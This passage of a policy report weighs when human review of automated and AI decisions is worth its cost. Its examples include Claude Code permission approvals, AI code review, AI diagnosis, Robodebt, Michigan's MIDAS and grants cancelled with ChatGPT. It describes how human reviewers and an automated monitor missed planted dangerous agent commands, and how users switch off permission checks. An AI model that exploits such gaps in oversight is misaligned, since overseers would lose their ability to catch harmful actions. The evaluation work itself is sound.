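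People who used AI did clearly better than people who worked without it, which supports giving caseworkers an AI tool. This result does not show that an office which already has the tool should keep the caseworker, because that depends on how the two together compare with the AI alone. Where the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person made the results worse.

In one set of experiments, researchers kept the AI system's accuracy, the screen layout and the pool of participants the same and changed only the task. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. In identifying birds, people working alone were right 81% of the time, and people working with the AI were right 90% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. For every 1,000 hotel reviews, people therefore changed 40 more of the AI's answers from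 right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

The meta-analysis has two relevant limits. It measures average performance, so a trivial mistake and a disastrous one count the same unless the original researchers weighted them. Its experiments also predate current models, which could change the averages. But as AI systems improve, more tasks will fall into the group where people made the results worse, unless the way people review also changes.

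Training might be that change. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case.

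Results tended to be better when people received feedback, especially when the AI system also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = +0.30), although the margin of error includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Feedback is also hard to provide in a benefits office, which may learn that a refusal was wrong only if the claimant appeals months later.

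### What a 97% approval rate means

AI agents that write software now ask people to approve many actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, attributes frequent approval to "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

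A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are inattentive, because most commands are probably safe. Suppose reviewers in two benefits offices each see 10,000 decisions and approve 9,700.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the system makes | 100 | 800 |
| Mistakes the reviewers reverse | 90 | 200 |
| Correct decisions the reviewers reverse | 210 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
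| Mistakes that get through | 10 | 600 |

A manager cannot tell the two offices apart from their approval rates alone. She could plant 100 known mistakes among each office's real decisions, without telling the reviewers which ones, and remove them before they take effect. The first office's reviewers would catch about 90 and the second office's about 25. Reviewing 100 planted claims at five minutes each would take one person about a day.

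Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a large piece of work, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of the rejected plans may not have contained errors, since a developer may reject a plan because she has changed her mind. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a long series of small ones.

### A test with planted errors

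Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran.

The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user, and it blocked 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

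| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, compared with the 937 that auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses, and the testers did worse on those commands.

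The testers also got worse with repetition, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Adding approval steps can therefore make each one less effective. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, though, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

These results come from Anthropic, which sells the product and gains when customers let its agent work longer without interruption. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers might be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how often either check stopped safe commands. Without that rate, readers can't judge from the 89% catch rate whether the check is useful, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

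Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

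### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of changes that undid an earlier change did not rise.

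Human reviewers did not keep up. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The steady revert rate has several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Human comments may never have prevented many serious mistakes, since reviewers also comment to teach colleagues or tidy the style. Or more mistakes may have got through unnoticed, because developers have to find a fault before they can revert it. He et al. take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that reverts don't capture many defects or problems that make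 code harder to maintain.

The number of mistakes can also grow while their share stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high as they would have been without AI, while pull requests overall were 1.8 times as high. If each revert takes the same amount of work to deal with, the total work rose too.

In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in projects from 224 organizations, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no traceable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower.

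The depth of review fell further. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Cleaner code might need fewer comments, but comments would also fall in both groups if reviewers were spreading the same attention over more code.

The people who know a project least don't always get more scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

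### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Medicine is a hard case for human review. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system the company announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system simulates a panel of medical experts who decide together what to ask and which tests to order.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for.

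MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for general physicians using textbooks and the internet and 22% for those without them, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The report also cites TechCrunch's criticism that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Specialists would presumably have narrowed the gap.

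Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why a person should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons, if she could do better by following the AI's advice every time. The answer depends on whether she can solve some of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and whether she can tell which ones they are.

Suppose a doctor who is right 36% of the time reviews 1,000 of the system's diagnoses, of which 830 are right and 170 are wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she would reach the right diagnosis in about 61 of the 170 cases it got wrong, but a wrong one in about 531 of the 830 it got right. Whether her review reduces errors depends on which diagnoses she overrides.

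| What the doctor does | System's mistakes she corrects | Correct diagnoses she spoils | Correct diagnoses in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 830 |
| Overrides whenever she disagrees | 61 | 531 | 360 |
| Overrides when she is fairly confident | 40 | 80 | 790 |
| Overrides only on strong evidence | 30 | 10 | 850 |
| Overrides only when she is right | 61 | 0 | 891 |

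A much weaker reviewer can therefore improve a strong system, but only if she is about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one, according to the formula given earlier. If the system's accuracy rose to 95%, she would have to be 19 times as likely.

The possible gain shrinks if she and the system find the same cases difficult. If she could solve only 10% of the cases the system missed, she could add at most 17 correct diagnoses per 1,000. This problem arose with Anthropic's testers, who did worst on the commands that the automated check missed.

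But a doctor at a bedside may know things that the system does not. In the Microsoft test, all the information came from the case file, so nobody could notice that a patient looked frightened or had stopped taking a medicine. The physicians' 36% is also how often they found a diagnosis themselves, which may be harder than recognizing that a proposed one does not fit. Microsoft did not have doctors review the system's answers in these comparisons. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Microsoft's next study will test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in a Boston emergency department.

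A hospital could also order another test when the doctor and the AI disagree, instead of changing the diagnosis immediately. This would take some time and money, but the doctor's doubts alone would not replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

### Slowing the reviewer on purpose

Designers can slow down people who approve too quickly, for example by requiring them to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think, in an experiment with 199 participants. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

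Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer keeps a reviewer from simply adopting it. Holmberg and colleagues point out that she may instead become attached to her own answer, and that she still has to make sense of an analysis she took no part in. If a doctor is usually wrong when she disagrees with the system, that attachment could do more harm than automation bias.

It also takes as long as doing the work without AI. The benefits office would need its full 104 reviewers, plus about 21 more if comparing each answer with the system's took another minute per claim. Glancing at each claim for 30 seconds would take only about 10 people in total, which is why it is tempting. The office could use the slower method only for its 1,500 refusals, which would take about 19 people, including the time for comparison.

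Holmberg and colleagues describe lighter alternatives meant to keep people engaged. A system can set out the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one, or ask the reviewer about her reasoning. They do not measure how many mistakes each would catch.

Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried a method that adds less work. Stackpole describes in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* how they asked people to write two company summaries with AI. A tool colored parts of the text to mark possible falsehoods, matches with reliable sources, or facts the AI had left out. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all three kinds of highlighting, two kinds, or none.

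Participants with two kinds of highlighting caught more errors and omissions than those with none, without taking much longer. Stackpole gives no figures for either result, so readers can't calculate the extra time spent per additional error caught. The highlighting slowed people down, but it also showed them where to look. A comparison group that had to wait equally long in front of plain text would show whether the pause itself helped.

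The participants were no more likely to say that the highlighting had made them more accurate. Renée Gosline, who led the research at MIT, thinks this suggests that people overestimate their ability to spot AI errors. An organization therefore cannot rely on asking its reviewers whether they catch mistakes. Planting errors and checking how many the reviewers find would be a better test.

People also get around checks that annoy them. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let almost any command run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If each request came with a compulsory 30-second pause, a developer who receives 100 requests a day would spend 50 minutes waiting, and many developers would probably look for a way to turn the pause off.

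## Errors found by appeals and courts after automated decisions

When an organization removes the human reviewer, the people affected have to find its mistakes themselves, usually by appealing or going to court. Australia and Michigan both did this with benefit claims in the 2010s. Both systems followed fixed rules that people had written, so neither was AI in the modern sense. But officials later examined the results, so the cases show which errors appeals caught and missed.

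### How Robodebt turned honest reports into debts

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) began a new search for people who had been overpaid benefits because they under-reported their wages. It compared the wages they had reported with the tax office's records. Staff had previously reviewed such mismatches by hand, according to Royal Commission findings quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). Under the new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, software reviewed them instead.

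The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains the method. DHS took the tax office's figure for a person's yearly pay and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the pay she had reported for a fortnight on benefits, DHS asked her to prove her report was right. If she couldn't, DHS demanded money back.

Suppose a shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job, receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other half and correctly reports that she has no wages. Her average pay over the whole year is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, a simplified version of the real rule, her supposed overpayment is

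0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights, that added up to a debt of $5,850, although she owed nothing. She could clear it by sending in her payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might need payslips from a job she had left five years earlier.

Uneven earnings like hers were normal. Austaxpolicy reports that only about 5% of people who earned money while on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. For young people on benefits, the share was below 3%.

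### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DHS manager, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

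By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality. DHS paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating within the law, and DHS resumed it. The commission cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because too little of the evidence against them was admissible in a criminal trial.

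Individual appeals caught the error. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit disputes, ruled against averaging, and similar rulings followed. But according to *Like reading your own obituary* in The Canberra Times, DHS neither appealed these rulings nor changed its method. An appeal to the tribunal's next level would have made the cases public. Without one, a claimant who won could escape her own debt while DHS kept sending the same demand to others.

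The averaging continued until late 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that parts of it broke the law. Deanna Amato, whom DHS had pursued, had also taken her case to the Federal Court. The judge ordered, with the government's consent, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, according to a Senate report quoted by barnoldlaw (2022).

The judgment in a later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), records that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, since a debt with no legal basis can still be roughly the right amount. The government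 cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected through averaging.

### The cost of Robodebt and the Royal Commission's findings

The people affected received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, then uncovered facts that led the parties to reopen the settlement. In June 2026, Beach approved a new one, which gives about 125,000 registered claimants a further A$475 million, or A$3,800 each on average (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The lawyers running the settlement expected to start paying claimants before the end of 2026.

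The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of this seems to be the unlawful debts themselves, since the A$1.763 billion in debts, the A$112 million paid in 2022 and the full A$548.5 million cost of the new settlement add up to A$2.42 billion. The government never had a right to the debts, so the extra cost of the mistake was closer to A$660 million, plus wasted staff time. That figure leaves out much of the harm to the people the government pursued, some of whom went without food or took their own lives.

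In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that the tribunal, the Ombudsman and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme, according to text reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address these failures. Officials sending a proposal to Cabinet ministers would have to attach any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level rulings, and agencies would normally stop collecting a debt while someone disputed it. The commission also recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions and that the government consider giving an independent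 body the power to audit them.

### Michigan checked the people who had not appealed

Michigan's unemployment agency had financial reasons to look harder for fraud. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession, and the state auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (University of Michigan, 2024). The agency spent $47 million on MIDAS, a fraud-detection system whose questionnaires often went to mailboxes that people did not check.

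Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MIDAS produced 53,633 findings of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, citing records obtained by the *Detroit Free Press*, reports that one cause was a fault in importing data, so the system often made fraud findings from incomplete information.

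The agency then widened its review, and by August 2017 it had checked more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed their fraud penalties. It reversed about 44,000 of them (WKAR, 2017). This total is larger than the number of automated findings, so it must include cases in which staff had taken part.

| Fraud findings examined | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|
| Findings that people appealed, in a February 2016 audit | 92% |
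| First 22,427 automated findings reviewed | 93% |
| Cases the agency reviewed in early 2017 | 47.5% |
| All 62,000 or so cases without an appeal | about 70% |

The 92% figure comes from Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), and the 47.5% figure from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the first 22,427 cases are part of the final total, about 58% of the remaining findings were reversed. A reversal means the agency no longer thought the person had committed fraud, though the person may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

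Appeals therefore missed tens of thousands of errors in Michigan because many innocent people did not appeal. The agency did not properly notify people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to the state auditor's findings as reported by Open Minds. The state also collected money from the mistakes. A fund made up mostly of fraud fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database.

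The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually refunded more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

### What would differ with modern AI

Both governments could have found their mistakes with a simple test because a fixed rule gives the same result whenever the facts are the same. Entering the shop worker's figures into the Robodebt formula would have produced the same false debt every time. A language model may answer two similar cases differently, and a small change in wording can alter the result, so a few successful tests are weaker evidence that it will get the next case right.

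A modern system might also have avoided some of the errors. With the shop worker's employment dates, it could probably have detected that she had earned all her wages before she claimed benefits. But a better model cannot recover missing information. DHS used a yearly total, and MIDAS often lacked data because of the import fault.

Both agencies shifted the burden of proving a mistake onto the claimant, and this had nothing to do with the type of software they used. An agency could use a language model to write the same demands and send them to the same unread mailboxes.

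### Appeals against refusals of medical care

Roughly half the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, use private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans pay for some kinds of care, such as a hospital stay, only if the insurer first agrees that the patient needs it. This check on the doctor's decision, called prior authorization, can prevent waste. A similar program for non-emergency ambulance trips saved the public part of Medicare about $650 million over four years.

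The health research group KFF has the fullest recent figures on appeals. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. In 2025, insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. The 2025 data cover the largest insurers and separate out urgent requests, so the difference between the two years may not be a real change.

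People won about 80% of their appeals against insurers' refusals in 2024. Insurers' overall error rate could be different because, as with lawsuits, people choose which cases to pursue, and that choice affects the success rate. Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed 115 and won about 93. If they appealed mainly when a refusal was clearly wrong, perhaps only 5% of the other 885 were mistakes. Insurers would then have been wrong in about 137 of the 1,000 cases, or 14%. If people gave up for reasons unrelated to their case, such as illness or confusing letters, the 885 could have been wrong as often as the appealed refusals, and the total would be about 807.

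Michigan's review is one of the few cases in which an agency checked decisions about people who had not appealed. About 70% of those decisions were wrong, a lower rate than among people who had appealed, but high enough to show that the lack of an appeal is poor evidence that a decision was right. The 70% figure cannot be applied to Medicare Advantage, where doctors submit the requests and insurers approve more than 90% of them.

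A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, the insurer correctly applied its rules to the papers it had, but the patient still waited longer for care. Reversal rates also differ between companies, with Kaiser reversing 51% of appealed refusals and Centene 95.5%.

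Much less is known about how algorithms affect these refusals. KFF writes that insurers use AI to review some requests, but the government data do not show which ones or what kind of care each request was for. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) cites a report by the health department's inspector general, which found that refusal rates for stays in skilled nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23% across 19 insurers. A gap that wide suggests that company policy matters a great deal, but strict policies can come from managers as well as from software.

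Better evidence may be coming. In January 2026 the government began testing AI-assisted prior authorization for some services in the public part of Medicare, in six states. It is also collecting more detailed data from private plans. To learn what the software adds, the government would need to record when an algorithm recommended a refusal, then have independent doctors check a random sample of those refusals, including ones nobody appealed.

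### Grants that officials cancelled with help from ChatGPT

The best-documented case involving a language model comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and education. In March 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, began looking for NEH grants to cancel, according to a May 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York.

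NEH staff had already marked which grants they thought involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, then pasted the short description of each grant that staff had marked as unrelated into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

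ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient Jewish texts and for one to digitize books with movable flaps, which it said promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts." The question encouraged such answers because almost any humanities project relates in some way to a group of people. A more capable model might have answered no for the plastics history, but it could also have found a connection wherever Fox asked for one.

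Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, noticed the problem without knowing that anyone had used ChatGPT. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the stated reason showed no DEI component, but he added that the decision was Fox's. The DOGE employees rejected his advice, and by April 3 they had sent organizations 1,208 cancellations under McDonald's name.

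Scholars' groups sued, and the judge ruled the cancellations unconstitutional 13 months later. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, but the judge answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument," according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. The ruling did not automatically restore the money. In 2025 the same court had declined to order NEH to pay the grants because it believed only a different court could issue such an order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

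It is hard to say how much of this was an AI error. The final list combined ChatGPT's answers with NEH staff ratings, so the total does not show how many grants were listed only because of ChatGPT. The DOGE employees also told NEH that they wanted to cancel grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not they involved DEI. They might have cancelled the plastics history grant even if ChatGPT had answered no.

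### Whether an earlier check would have been cheaper

In all three cases the mistakes spread widely before anyone stopped them, and in at least two, a clear warning came before most of the damage.

| | Robodebt | Michigan | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | Over 4 years | Nearly 2 years | 13 months until the ruling |
| How far it reached | About 433,000 people | 53,633 automated findings | At least 1,208 grants |
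| What ended or overturned it | A court case and the Solicitor-General's advice | Staff review, which the agency brought in shortly before a critical audit | A lawsuit by scholars' groups |
| Earlier warning | Legal advice in 2014 | Successful appeals | The acting chairman's email |

Testing the scheme before launch would have cost far less than the compensation. If DHS had chosen 100 proposed debts at random and had an officer spend five hours on each to find the person's real fortnightly pay, the test would have cost A$50,000 at A$100 an hour. The two rounds of compensation came to A$587 million, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping the scheme would have saved A$587,000 on average, more than ten times the cost of the test. In Michigan, a caseworker who checked 20 findings from the batch with the 93% error rate would, on average, have found about 19 wrong.

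But in Australia, a check before launch found the legal problem, and officials kept the finding from the ministers who could have acted on it. The scheme's backers expected it to save A$1.7 billion, so they had a strong reason not to look for flaws. McDonald, too, saw mistakes in time but had no power to prevent them. An early test is an easy way to prevent errors only if the person who runs it can stop the launch or at least make the results public.

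These cases also became known because the errors were so large. An automated system that worked well, or made only a few unnoticed mistakes, would not have led to a Royal Commission. Like studies of only those projects that drew lawsuits, these cases therefore cannot show how often early checks are worthwhile.

Rarer errors would also be much harder to find in advance. If a system gets one decision in 200 wrong, a tester has to check about 600 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. At five hours each, that would take 3,000 hours, and a single mistake might not be enough to identify the cause. An agency with such a system would still depend on appeals to find many of its errors, so it would need to make sure people receive its notices, and to apply what it learns from one successful appeal to everyone in the same position.

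## When a check is worth the delay

An office pays for a check every time it uses one, but the check helps only when it finds a mistake. To decide whether to keep it, the office can compare the loss that the check prevents on average with what it costs on average. It should keep the check if

p·d·L > c + k·t + (1 − p)·f·B

The table defines each term and gives an invented figure for one decision at the benefits office.

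| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the decision is wrong | 2% |
| d | Share of wrong decisions that the check catches and corrects | 30% |
| L | Loss from a wrong decision that stands | $5,000 |
| c | Cost of the review | $20 |
| k | Cost of each day of delay | $1 |
| t | Days of delay | 2 |
| f | Share of sound decisions that the check wrongly stops | 1% |
| B | Loss when the check stops a sound decision | $200 |

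The gain is 0.02 × 0.30 × $5,000 = $30 per decision. The cost is $20 for the review, $2 for the delay and $1.96 for false stops, or about $24. The check therefore saves about $6 per decision, or about $60,000 a day for 10,000 daily claims.

If tired reviewers catch only 10% of the mistakes, the gain falls to $10 and the check is not worth the delay. The check breaks even when they catch 24%. Anthropic's testers, who had a different task, rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

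The formula given earlier for when review reduces the number of errors is a special case of this rule, in which review and delay cost nothing and a false stop does as much harm as a missed mistake. (The letter c stood for something else there.)

L should include only the harm that nothing else would prevent. If a claimant would win an appeal after three months, L counts only the harm she suffers in those three months, not the loss of the whole benefit. L can also vary between people, so an office could set it much higher for families who might lose their homes.

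### Older versions of the rule

American courts already weigh similar factors when they decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether officials could stop a man's disability payments before giving him a hearing. It weighed the interest of the person affected, the risk of a wrong decision, the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

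The Court used no numbers, and it let officials stop the payments before a hearing. People who won a later hearing received everything they had missed, so the loss seemed temporary. In dissent, Justice Brennan noted that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure. Six years earlier, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the size of L.

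*Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule for when a manufacturer should inspect incoming parts. The manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share of bad parts is higher than the result, it should inspect every part, and otherwise none.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each chip and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of chips were faulty. Only 0.015% were, so testing all 60 chips in each set wasted nearly $18. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later. Checking every transaction paid off, although only one in 1,000 was wrong.

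Deming's rule assumes that inspectors miss nothing, that inspection causes no delay or false stops, and that the process is stable. Papadakis, a quality engineer who examined how the rule worked in manufacturing, called it critical that the company monitor the process continuously and keep any batch made while the process is out of control from reaching the inspector. In several of his examples, the process never became good enough for the company to stop inspecting everything.

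An AI system can suddenly become unstable if its supplier replaces the underlying model, so an office that was right to stop reviewing every decision still needs to check some of them. SPC for Excel gives the same advice for factory parts.

Reviewing either every decision or none makes sense only when the decisions are alike. Suppose a tenth of the benefits office's claims involve irregular income and have an error rate of 11%, while the rest have a rate of 1%. The average is still 2%. Reviewing a claim with irregular income prevents an average loss of $165, while reviewing an ordinary one prevents $15. The office should review only the claims with irregular income. It would gain about $141,000 a day, compared with $60,000 for reviewing everything, and would need a tenth of the staff.

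### What a sample of decisions can reveal

The office can estimate p by sampling decisions, but a small sample may look better than it should. With an error rate of 2%, the chance that at least one of 100 decisions is wrong is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A reviewer who spots 30% of errors has only a 0.6% chance of noticing one in any given decision. Her chance of noticing at least one among the 100 is

1 − 0.994^100 ≈ 45%

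More than half the time, she would report finding nothing wrong. She would need to examine about 500 decisions to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one error, or about 1,500 if she spotted only 10% of errors.

A larger sample does not solve the problem if the office assumes she finds every error. Among 1,000 decisions, she would find about six of the 20 errors. If the office then entered 0.6% as p, the gain would appear to be $9 instead of $30, and the office would drop a check worth keeping. It should divide 0.6% by her catch rate of 30% to get the true rate of 2%. It can learn her catch rate by planting known mistakes.

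Sampling works much better when errors share a cause. If the system misreads a type of payslip that appears in 2% of claims, the same reviewer, checking 100 claims a day, has a 95% chance of noticing the fault within five working days. Her checks cost $2,000 a day, compared with $200,000 for reviewing every claim. In those five days the system will decide about 1,000 claims wrongly, but staff can find and correct them once the fault is known. That is soon enough if the claimants can wait a week, but not if they have already missed the rent. Sampling also fails if the reviewer never notices that kind of mistake.

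### How far the infrastructure evidence applies

None of the NEPA studies measured how often agencies' plans are wrong, what share of mistakes review catches, or how often review stops a sound plan, so they cannot supply p, d or f for an AI system. They can still suggest which conditions make a check useful, but four differences affect how far those lessons apply.

The most obvious difference is the size of the delay. In the earlier discounting example, a 4.5-year delay cost the public $197 million, while an environmental impact statement costs an agency about $5.8 million in contractors' fees. Delay makes up about 97% of the combined cost. At the benefits office, delay makes up less than 10% of the cost, and the reviewer's time makes up more than 80%. So evidence that years of waiting are expensive is a poor argument against a five-minute review.

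The size of a decision also affects how much harm a check must prevent to be worth the delay. If one power line in five contained a serious mistake and review caught half of them, the average mistake would have to cost more than $2 billion to justify the full delay, even without counting false stops. If the company needed three years for other permits anyway, about $670 million would be enough. A single benefits mistake costs far less, which weakens the case for having a person approve each decision. But an office that makes thousands of similar decisions can measure its error and catch rates within weeks, which BLM cannot do for power lines, so the case for testing and sampling is stronger there.

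Power lines are also physical, so correcting a mistake is expensive once the towers stand in a wetland, and L is high. An unnecessary request for a payslip does little harm, and the office can withdraw the request the same day. When an AI system's decisions are easy to reverse, that is a reason to act first and check later. But construction takes years, which gives people time to notice a mistake before all the damage is done, while an AI system can stop a payment or delete a file in seconds. If the action is hard to undo, its speed is a reason to add a short hold.

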